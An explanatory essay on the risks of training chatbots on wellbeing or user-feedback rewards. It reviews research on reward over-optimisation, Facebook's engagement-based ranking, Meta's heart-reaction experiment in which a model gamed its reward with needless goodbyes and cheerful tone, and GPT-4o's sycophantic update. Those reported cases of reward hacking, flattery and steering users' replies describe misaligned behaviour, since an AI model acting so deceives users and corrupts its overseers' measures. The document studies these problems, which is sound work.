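Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as best-of-n gets stronger. A rise followed by a fall is therefore one of four possible patterns. The true reward can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. They give a method for finding the best stopping point, but it needs some measurements of the true reward.

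The kind of errors the proxy makes determines which pattern appears. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding a constant to every score does no harm because the ranking of replies stays the same. A classifier that rates everyone 0.1 too happy is therefore fine as a reward, though it would mislead anyone using it to report how happy users are. If it adds the 0.1 only when the assistant has used the word "proud", it becomes a problem as a reward because it can rank replies with that word above better ones.

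Aouad and colleagues worked out how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of data. The gain in true reward grows roughly like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. The smaller of the two sets the limit. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data helps, but slowly. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

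In these experiments the gold model is right by definition. With a wellbeing reward, the classifier takes the gold model's place by supplying the labels, but it only estimates users' actual wellbeing. Labelling more conversations makes the reward model match the classifier more closely without making the classifier more accurate. A developer could stop training where the classifier's score peaks and still have passed the point where users benefited most. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiment leaves out is the equivalent gap between what labellers choose and what people really want.

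The same goes for retraining the reward model as the chatbot changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of retraining, spread evenly over the same total distance, would add βd log k to the true score. That could be a large improvement, but it requires fresh labels from whatever defines the true score, because labels from the same classifier would repeat its mistakes.

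### Why a good correlation can fail

A careful developer would check the score against questionnaires before training on it, but the score might be unsafe to use even if people with higher scores also reported feeling better. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain why in *Correlated Proxies*. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward for the behaviour of some base policy, such as the chatbot before training, and they define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under that policy.

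One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while everyone on the ramps was stuck. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the original data contained almost no examples of what happens when a car does.

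The gratitude exercise could fail in the same way. If it appears in only 1% of past replies, it barely affects the correlation between scores and questionnaires, even if it always produces a high score and never helps anyone. Once training makes it appear in 80% of replies, the old correlation no longer applies.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much protection a given correlation provides. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and gains are in standard deviations, then

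true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Here χ² (chi-squared divergence) is another measure of how far the policy has moved from the base policy. True reward is certain to improve only if the proxy's gain exceeds the square-root term. A higher correlation shrinks that term, but not by much until r is large. At r = 0.37, the correlation *The Language of Well-Being* found between observers' ratings and students' positive emotions, √(1 − r²) is 0.93, so the term is only 7% smaller than for a proxy with almost no correlation. At r = 0.9, it is 56% smaller. A weak correlation therefore gives little assurance that training on the proxy won't do harm, though it doesn't show that it will.

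Rare but enormous errors can make a proxy fail even if the policy hardly changes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards that are the sum of the true value and an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Their main result concerns heavy-tailed errors, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

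Suppose one in a billion of the starting model's replies gets an absurd score of 1,000. A policy that gives such replies once in every thousand conversations raises its average reward by about 1. It behaves like the starting model in the other 999, so its KL divergence from that model is only about 0.013. If the scoring error is heavy-tailed, the policy can use ever rarer replies with more extreme scores, and its average reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and users get no benefit.

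A wellbeing score between 0 and 1 rules out this extreme case, because no reply can score 1,000. But some classifiers compute an unbounded number before converting it to a probability, and a developer who used that number as the reward would lose this protection. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested didn't appear to have heavy tails, though.

Yet over-optimisation happens with ordinary reward models too. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the models' errors depend on the true value. For example, a classifier might be perfectly accurate for people who are doing very well or very badly, and noisy but right on average for everyone in between. It would have no overall bias, but its very highest scores would mostly go to people in the middle whom it happened to overrate, so selecting for ever higher scores would stop finding people who are doing very well.

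*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studied this dependence mathematically. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, pushing up the proxy keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores falls to zero, so a vanishing correlation doesn't prove harm. The paper also constructed a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is lowest, and pushing up the proxy drives the goal down to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also found that optimisation can go from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier compared with the goal's.

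With a wellbeing score, the worry is that the people who feel worst may insist most convincingly that they are fine. Some people do hide distress this way, but we would need data to find out how common it is in conversations with chatbots, because it can't be worked out mathematically.

### What a KL penalty can and can't do

Some defences try to improve the reward, for example by combining several scorers. A KL penalty instead keeps the policy close to the behaviour on which the developer checked the reward. This often works well enough. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training with a KL penalty raised the share of answers that a judge model preferred to reference answers from 26% to 53% for the largest model tested, with smaller gains for two smaller models. But penalising the size of the training gradient worked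 better, most clearly when the reward model was weak. A wellbeing reward model would probably be weak, because classifiers have so far matched self-reports poorly.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty is enough if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Independence is unlikely here, because a classifier's mistakes about people depend on how those people are doing. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early, because the true score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

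*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that with a KL penalty, the policy still optimises the same flawed reward, just within a smaller region. It also notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models has dropped the penalty. Dropping it seems easier to defend when the reward comes from fixed rules that check whether an answer is correct than when it comes from a classifier's estimate of how someone feels.

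A small region also doesn't guarantee safety, because it may already contain a bad habit. In the example with the gratitude exercise, the starting model already had the habit, and training only had to make it more common. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which training was already making the model hack less, and a stronger penalty pulled it back towards its old behaviour, which lowered its accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the starting model behaves better than the one training would otherwise produce. If a chatbot is already sycophantic, keeping it close to its starting point preserves the sycophancy.

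The usual penalty compares replies one at a time, which is its most serious limitation for a wellbeing reward. In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on insulin's cost. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy by the usual measure, but over many doses the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. The alternative is to penalise changes in the situations the policy leads to, such as the patients' glucose levels, as well as changes in its actions.

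| True reward (higher is better) | Traffic | Glucose | Chat replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on each action | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. In all three settings, training without a penalty had disastrous results, which the KL penalty prevented. But glucose patients did no better with the KL penalty than under the base policy, while the penalty on situations helped them a lot. These results somewhat overstate how well every penalty works, because the researchers chose each one's strength using the true reward, which a developer with only a wellbeing score couldn't do.

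For single chat replies, penalising situations and penalising actions are equivalent, so the small advantage in the last column comes only from using χ² instead of KL. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this changes when training covers whole conversations. A wellbeing reward is meant for that kind of training. If each reply is only slightly more inviting than before, the KL penalty stays small, but getting such replies every night for a year could still leave someone much more dependent on the chatbot than the original model would have. To penalise that change directly, the developer would have to track how users are doing over months, including those who have stopped chatting.

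## What happened when recommender systems used wellbeing metrics

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". It had just over two billion monthly users at the time, and it said the change would be good for their wellbeing. Facebook was optimising a proxy for wellbeing, without a classifier to estimate how users felt. A former employee later leaked many of the internal documents about the results.

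### From a value to a ranking

News Feed is a recommender system, software that chooses which items to show each user. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes how most large ones work. Moderation removes posts that break the rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. The system scores and sorts the candidates, and many systems make a final pass to add variety.

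The score is typically a weighted sum. Models predict how likely this user is to like the post, comment on it, share it and so on, and the system computes

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight that the company gives it. Other signals, such as the credibility of the source, can be added in the same way. The predictions can be perfectly accurate and the feed still bad for people, because the weights determine which actions the system tries to produce.

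Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, looked at how companies had built values into recommender systems and found three common steps. Designers identify an outcome they care about. They turn it into something a computer can measure, usually with a classifier trained on human labels. Then they adjust the system to produce more or less of it, which they can do by adding the measure to the training objective, using it to decide which product changes to launch, or moving posts up and down directly.

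Early recommenders often ranked items by expected clicks, which rewarded clickbait, or catchy titles on poor articles. Yahoo and Facebook added the time people spent on the page after clicking. Most large systems later used classifiers trained on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, which worked better. Clickbait is about the easiest case because a person can tell whether a title was misleading by reading the article, whereas nobody can tell from a comment thread whether the people in it will be less lonely next month.

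### Why Facebook chose interaction

Ginsberg and Burke, who both worked for Facebook, set out the scientific case in *Hard Questions* (2017), a month before the change. They argued that scrolling passively tends to make people feel worse, while talking to people they care about tends to make them feel better. In a University of Michigan experiment, one randomly chosen group of students spent ten minutes reading Facebook, while another group posted or chatted with friends on it. By that evening, the readers felt worse than the others. In a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and timeline posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support, especially if they talked with close friends, but broadcasting status updates wasn't enough.

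The evidence for the benefits of active use was weaker than this suggests. The Carnegie Mellon result is a correlation, which may arise because people who are starting to feel better write to their friends more. The Institute for Social Research's *Passive Facebook use undermines how a person feels* describes two studies in which passive use lowered people's mood, mainly through envy, but active use made no difference. A later review by Valkenburg found that most studies didn't support the expected links between either kind of use and wellbeing.

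Facebook also had a business reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported from the leaked documents, in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. The two motives can be compatible because, as one employee said in a training video, people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. But when a company uses one measure for two purposes, success at one can easily look like success at the other.

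Facebook publicly described the change in terms of friendship. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who then ran News Feed, promised more posts that start conversations, such as a friend asking for advice, and fewer from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

### Thirty points for a comment

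Facebook built the first version of the metric in just over a month, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the leaked documents. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the weights partly reflected what kept people posting, which isn't the same as what made them feel better.

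On the resulting scale, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, an RSVP to an event was worth 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant. Facebook could then multiply the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

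Suppose the feed has two candidates for one user, both from friends. The probabilities here are invented.

| Predicted action | Points | Holiday photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 10% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 8% |
| Comment of at least five words | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| Score | | 0.80 | 1.70 |

The user is three times as likely to like the photo, but the political post scores more than twice as high, almost entirely because of a 4% chance that the user writes a sentence under it. The scale gives that sentence 30 points even if it is an insult.

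The multipliers helped somewhat. The political post's score would fall to 0.51, below the photo's, if it came from a stranger, but it would score 0.85 and still rank first if it came from someone in the same group. People had said in the survey that whom they interacted with mattered more than how. But the points varied thirtyfold with the type of interaction and only about threefold with closeness, assuming friends counted in full.

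Facebook's measure of meaningful interaction awarded a point for every like, even though Ginsberg and Burke had cited a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

### Less time and more comments

Facebook (2018) announced with its annual results that it had reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. This is the best-known figure about time spent, but it has little to do with the new ranking. The drop came in the last quarter of 2017, before the January change, and the company attributed it to measures such as showing fewer viral videos. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) put the drop at about 5% of total time. It works out at about two minutes a day for each daily user.

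Accounts conflict on how the new ranking affected time spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that it declined, as Facebook had predicted. A company representative told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the 2018 change had significantly reduced time spent. But Metz, drawing on an internal note from November 2019, lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that increased. All three accounts could be right if people spent more time on the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook.

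The business results are clearer. Comments fell more slowly than before, and in most tests more people used Facebook each day. Some of the intended benefits also appeared. According to one internal memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. But in Facebook's repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

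### Angry and divisive posts

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed Facebook to complain that its ranking didn't really reward meaningful interactions and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed was struggling to find readers for its articles on animals and self-care.

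BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook, which had fallen, so Peretti had an interest in complaining. But Facebook's own analysts found the same pattern. One showed in a November 2018 memo that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. Others found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new ranking favoured heavily.

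Publishers and politicians then changed what they posted. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and they may prefer to blame an algorithm for their nastiest posts. Still, the incentive was real, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

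Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported in the Washington Post that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes since 2017. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Zuckerberg had once publicly encouraged a user to click "angry" to show dislike, although doing so would bring up more posts of that kind. In Myanmar, "haha" on a serious post was an insult, but it counted the same as "haha" on a joke.

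The angry emoji may have received slightly more attention than it deserves. Users clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions contributed about 2 billion points, while likes contributed 63 billion. If every predicted reaction to the political post in the table were angry, removing them all would lower its score from 1.70 to 1.30, still well above the photo's. Long comments probably did more to promote divisive posts than the emoji did, though angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts.

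The formula also had no upper limit. The average post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as high as a billion. When Facebook's systems flagged a post as harmful, they could cut its score in half, but a post with a billion points would still score far above average. A wellbeing score capped at 1 would avoid this problem.

### Corrections and the company's reply

Facebook corrected the formula slowly. It cut the value of an emoji reaction from five points to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. It also stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth as much as 15 likes.

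When Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction in its feed ranking to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they were just as active as before. Staff had proposed such changes since 2019, and managers had repeatedly turned them down. In this case, managers could have improved the feed earlier without hurting the business.

Other fixes did threaten engagement. Part of the formula boosted posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Facebook removed this boost for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020, after tests showed that doing so reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further. She wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was the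 metric Facebook had introduced two years earlier as a means to wellbeing. Facebook kept a harmful part of the formula because removing it might lower that metric.

In April 2018, Facebook staff found that the metric was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. They suggested relying on it less and recommending more videos. By the end of September, Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries, although the metric had been introduced to reduce passive video watching.

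Facebook disputed the press's account. A spokeswoman told CNN that the metric was no "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already counted, and that the company had tested three versions before launch. In a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company said research on wellbeing had driven the change and that it had kept refining the metric. It pointed out that political polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that polarising content also spreads on WhatsApp, which has no ranking algorithm.

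The memo is right that one ranking change can't explain a trend that began decades earlier. But neither the memo nor the leaked documents, which mostly concern what people posted and clicked, establish whether the change made people better or worse off. Facebook changed the feeds of two billion people in the name of their wellbeing, yet as of 2021, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues knew of no published data on the outcomes.

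### Ranking by predicted survey answers

Instead of guessing what a comment means, platforms can ask people. By 2016, Facebook had more than a thousand people a day rating their feeds and was surveying tens of thousands more. In *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, Zhang and Chen (2016) describe how users were asked to rate each story from one to five stars for how much they had wanted to see it. In *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019), Facebook announced two ranking changes based on surveys, one about users' closest friends and the other about which links they found worthwhile. YouTube surveys viewers about how satisfied they were with past recommendations.

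These surveys reach only a tiny share of users, and users don't want to answer a question after every post. Companies therefore train a model on the answers they have to predict, from a user's behaviour and the item itself, what any user would say about any item. The ranking formula can use this prediction in the same way as the predicted chance of a like. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes doing this with a survey that asks whether a post was "worth your time".

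In the example with the photo and the political post, suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that the user would call the photo worth their time and a 40% chance for the political post. The political post leads by 0.90 points, so the survey prediction needs a weight of more than 3 to put the photo first. With a weight of 2, the company could truthfully say that it ranks posts by what people find worthwhile, but this user would still see the political post first.

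Like a wellbeing score, and unlike a comment count, a predicted survey answer is a model's estimate of a judgement that the user hasn't given. The model that predicts it has an advantage over a classifier that only reads conversations, because its training labels come from users. A chatbot developer could get similar labels by asking a sample of users how they are doing, then train the classifier on their answers.

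But "worth your time" is a question about a single post, and someone can sincerely say yes forty times in an evening and still regret the evening. Surveys can also mislead because people give answers that make them look good, different groups use the same scale differently, and unhappy users may not answer at all. In their 2022 review of the field, Stray and colleagues describe predicted survey answers as a promising method but warn that companies have to keep checking them against real ones. Otherwise, over-optimisation can shift the ranking towards posts that the model wrongly predicts people will value.

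### Experiments on real feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, in which outside researchers re-ranked people's feeds without the platforms' help. The participants were 9,386 American adults who installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The extension left a control group's feeds unchanged and gave everyone else one of five alternative rankings. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

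All five rankings used classifiers based on language models. The first moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and the fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

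| Outcome, all five rankings combined | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Positive experiences on social media | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Wellbeing | No significant effect |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

These effects are tiny. A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move the average person from the 50th percentile of hostility to about the 49th. On a 100-point scale, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points, about two and a half years' worth of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. The effects might be larger if a platform made the change itself, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what other people chose to post.

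The rankings were designed to change political hostility, so their lack of effect on wellbeing doesn't show that a ranking designed to improve wellbeing would fail. It does suggest that filling a feed with posts a classifier labels compassionate does little for people's wellbeing. The experiment was precise enough to detect a very small change in hostility, so a large change in wellbeing would probably have shown up.

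The news ranking shows why measuring one outcome isn't enough. It reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, the most of any ranking, but made people's experience of social media worse by 0.068. If the researchers had measured only hostility, it would have looked like the best ranking. The ranking that moved compassion up and outrage down reduced hostility nearly as much (0.042) and didn't significantly worsen people's experience.

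Earlier experiments, run with Meta before the 2020 election, partly support the company's defence. Facebook's staff had blamed reshares for spreading angry content, but polarisation didn't change when researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds, or when they restored chronological order. However, experiments like these change what a few people see while publishers and parties carry on posting as before. They can't measure the harm Peretti and the Polish party described, which came from people writing different posts to suit the ranking.

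The clearest randomised result on wellbeing comes from an experiment in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues had people deactivate their social media accounts for four weeks. This led to more time with others offline and better subjective wellbeing, according to the 2022 survey of the field. The experiment measured the effect of the whole site, including the ranking. In a later experiment covered by the same survey, people who had taken a break or limited their screen time used social media less afterwards, which points to habit and trouble with self-control.

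Smitha Milli and colleagues studied the gap between engagement and satisfaction on Twitter. They found that the political tweets Twitter recommended left users feeling angry or sad, as Stray and colleagues report. A classifier that read only what users typed might have missed this, since most people who scroll past an upsetting tweet don't type anything.

Researchers at the telecoms company Telefónica matched the suggestions in a mobile health app to users' personalities, for example by suggesting social activities to extroverts, and found that this could meaningfully improve wellbeing. The app suggested things to do outside the app, whereas a feed mostly recommends more of its own content.

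### From feeds to chatbots

A wellbeing reward would avoid some of Facebook's mistakes. Facebook's formula counted an insult and a kind word as equally meaningful, but even a crude sentiment classifier would tell them apart. People also argued under BuzzFeed's post because thousands of others were there to argue with, and a private conversation with a chatbot has no crowd. A chatbot trained on a wellbeing score is therefore more likely to go wrong by soothing users than by provoking them.

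If a chatbot started to steer every sad user towards a cheerful last message, that could be harder to notice. Peretti could see which of his posts did well and write an angry email about it. A chatbot's conversations are private, so nobody else can see the steering, and the user has no other version of the conversation to compare it with.

Chatbots also have more control over the score. A feed can only choose from posts that someone has already written, so Facebook's incentives worked through publishers and political parties, who took months to learn which posts the ranking favored. A chatbot writes its own words, and training adjusts them to the reward directly, possibly before any user sees the result. It can also influence the user's reply, which the classifier will score. News Feed can show someone a post that might draw a comment, but a chatbot can ask "Does that feel a little lighter?"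 and most polite people will say yes.

Users also adapt to feeds over a longer period. In a 2018 presentation, one of the leaked documents Gizmodo published, a Facebook employee argued that good ranking had changed what it meant to add a friend. Because the feed hid dull posts, the employee argued, users could add people they barely knew without seeing their dull posts, so adding a friend went from meaning "I care about you" to "I might conceivably care about something you share someday." Other employees disagreed. If the argument is right, the research on talking to friends became less applicable as the feed improved, because "friend" no longer meant the same thing. A classifier tested on new users' messages could likewise become less accurate if what users mean by their messages changes over time.

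Mistakes are also harder to undo in a chatbot than in a recommender system. Facebook could set the weight of the angry emoji to zero and rank the same posts without it. A chat model's behavior is spread through its parameters, so removing a term from the reward changes nothing until the developer retrains the model. The developer also may not know which term caused the behavior.

Chatbot companies face almost the same pressure to protect the metric. Suppose a company reports its chatbot's average wellbeing score to executives every week, and an engineer proposes letting grieving users stay sad for longer before the model comforts them. Clinicians like the idea, but in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version, the score drops by 0.02. Under the rule Zuckerberg applied to Stepanov's proposal, the change would not launch.

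## Chat models trained on users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chat model to earn more heart reactions, a simpler signal than a wellbeing score, and then tested it on the public. Users of Meta AI, the company's chatbot, can leave these reactions by pressing and holding a reply and choosing a heart emoji.

### Training on hearts

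Han and colleagues mention several signals a company could use, including thumbs up or down, whether a user returns the next day, and the sentiment of the user's next message. The sentiment signal would have been very close to a wellbeing score. Meta chose hearts because there were enough of them, their meaning was clear, and they predicted retention, the share of users who are still active after a set time. New users who gave hearts were more likely to be using Meta AI 8 to 14 days after their first day, even after accounting for how many prompts they sent that day. But people who already like the chatbot will tend both to give hearts and to come back, so this doesn't show that a chatbot that collects more hearts will keep more users.

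Meta trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user would react to a reply with a heart, based on the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, but Meta chose the million training examples so that 10% had one. Given one reply that got a heart and one that didn't, the model scores the first higher about 85% of the time.

That is good for such a rare event, but the reward model learned mostly tone. It was bad at distinguishing true replies from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a reply that refuses their request.

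Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. In all three, the reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the reward for safety 0.3. The predicted heart had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each training step made the highest-scoring of four replies more likely, subject to a KL penalty. Meta compared the versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

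| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on hearts increased the number of hearts users gave. The aggressive version received about 1,280 per million replies, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a margin of error from 0.7% to 18.7%. It is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if every reply were independent, and one user can give many hearts.

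The loss in helpfulness is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues put it at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but those percentages are based on scores from a reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary. The gaps in score are more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the moderate version's gap of 0.07 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time, and the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means about 56%. Many users wouldn't notice a difference that small in a single reply, though it adds up over millions of replies.

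### Why "bye" paid

The aggressive version said goodbye to users who weren't leaving. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish, and the chatbot wished them well and said "bye". When the user typed more gibberish, the chatbot said goodbye again, and this went on for several turns.

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation. In Meta's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average reply, but the goodbye may not be the reason. For example, someone who gets help with a cover letter might thank the chatbot, then put a heart on its goodbye because the cover letter was good. The reward model learned only that hearts and goodbyes go together, and saying goodbye more often is easier for the chat model than improving every cover letter. Both versions trained on hearts also tended to close conversations in other ways, and asked about half as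 many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The goodbyes were the most visible problem, but they can't explain much of the gain. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 2.1% more of its replies than the baseline. Even if each of those replies became twice as likely to get a heart, total hearts would rise by only about 2%, but the actual increase was 28%. Other farewells may have contributed, but most of the rest presumably came from the change in tone. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

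Whether the cheerfulness was also reward hacking depends on whether it left people better off, which hearts don't measure. A man whose girlfriend has just left may put a heart on a warm reply because it got him through the evening, or because it was nice to read. Han and colleagues could identify the goodbyes as a hack because gibberish obviously doesn't call for a goodbye. There is no equally obvious sign that a reply is slightly too encouraging.

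Before this training, Meta had checked its reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. For each version, it averaged the predicted hearts on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the result with the change in hearts when that version went live. The correlation was 0.95, about as high as such checks get, but the check did not reveal that training would lead to the goodbyes.

One reason is that Meta hadn't trained any of the ten versions to raise the score, so none of them showed what a model trained that way would do. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator had the same gap. A more basic reason is that the score was correlated with hearts, which did go up roughly as predicted, but even a perfect correlation would have been no evidence about whether people wanted the goodbyes. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to screen new models only alongside separate checks of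 things like helpfulness and factual accuracy, since by itself it would give too much weight to positive tone.

Users give a heart on purpose, to one message, so nobody has to infer from a remark about sleep whether they feel better. But 99.9% of replies get no heart, whereas a classifier could score every conversation, including those of people who never react to anything. Training on wellbeing scores would also favor endings, and might do so more strongly. In the breakup example, the chatbot would earn more reward by prompting a polite "thanks, good night" a little early.

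### The GPT-4o update

Meta caught its problem in an experiment, but OpenAI's reached all users through a GPT-4o update, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The release began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, and complaints came immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) mentions a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told by ChatGPT that the idea had potential.

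Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

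Besides the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the update included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose an honest reply about the cereal cafe scores 0.2 points higher than a flattering one under the original training, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.12 points in favour of the flattering reply. Either change alone leaves the honest reply 0.08 points ahead, but both together put the flattering reply 0.04 points ahead. Testing the changes one at a time would miss this.

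It is uncertain how much of the problem came from training on users' thumbs ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, report that the company's teams traced it to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its published account, OpenAI also attributes part of the problem to the other changes. Outsiders can't settle this without the weights and the results of testing each change separately. The case is therefore weaker evidence about rewards than Meta's experiment, which changed only one weight, but it is better evidence about how a company decides what to launch.

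OpenAI's offline tests looked good. Some of its researchers were studying problems related to sycophancy, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy itself. In the A/B test, according to four employees, users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

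Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some testers had felt the model was slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In either case, OpenAI chose to rely on good numbers despite the unease of a few experts, and later called this "the wrong call".

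People in the A/B test liked HH, but the public reaction was terrible. One explanation is that flattery is pleasant in a single chat but seems ridiculous once people compare screenshots and see that the model flatters everyone. Another is that the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and typical users may have continued to like it. Both explanations are a concern for a wellbeing reward, because if most people enjoyed the flattery, a classifier that read their messages would probably have scored them as doing well.

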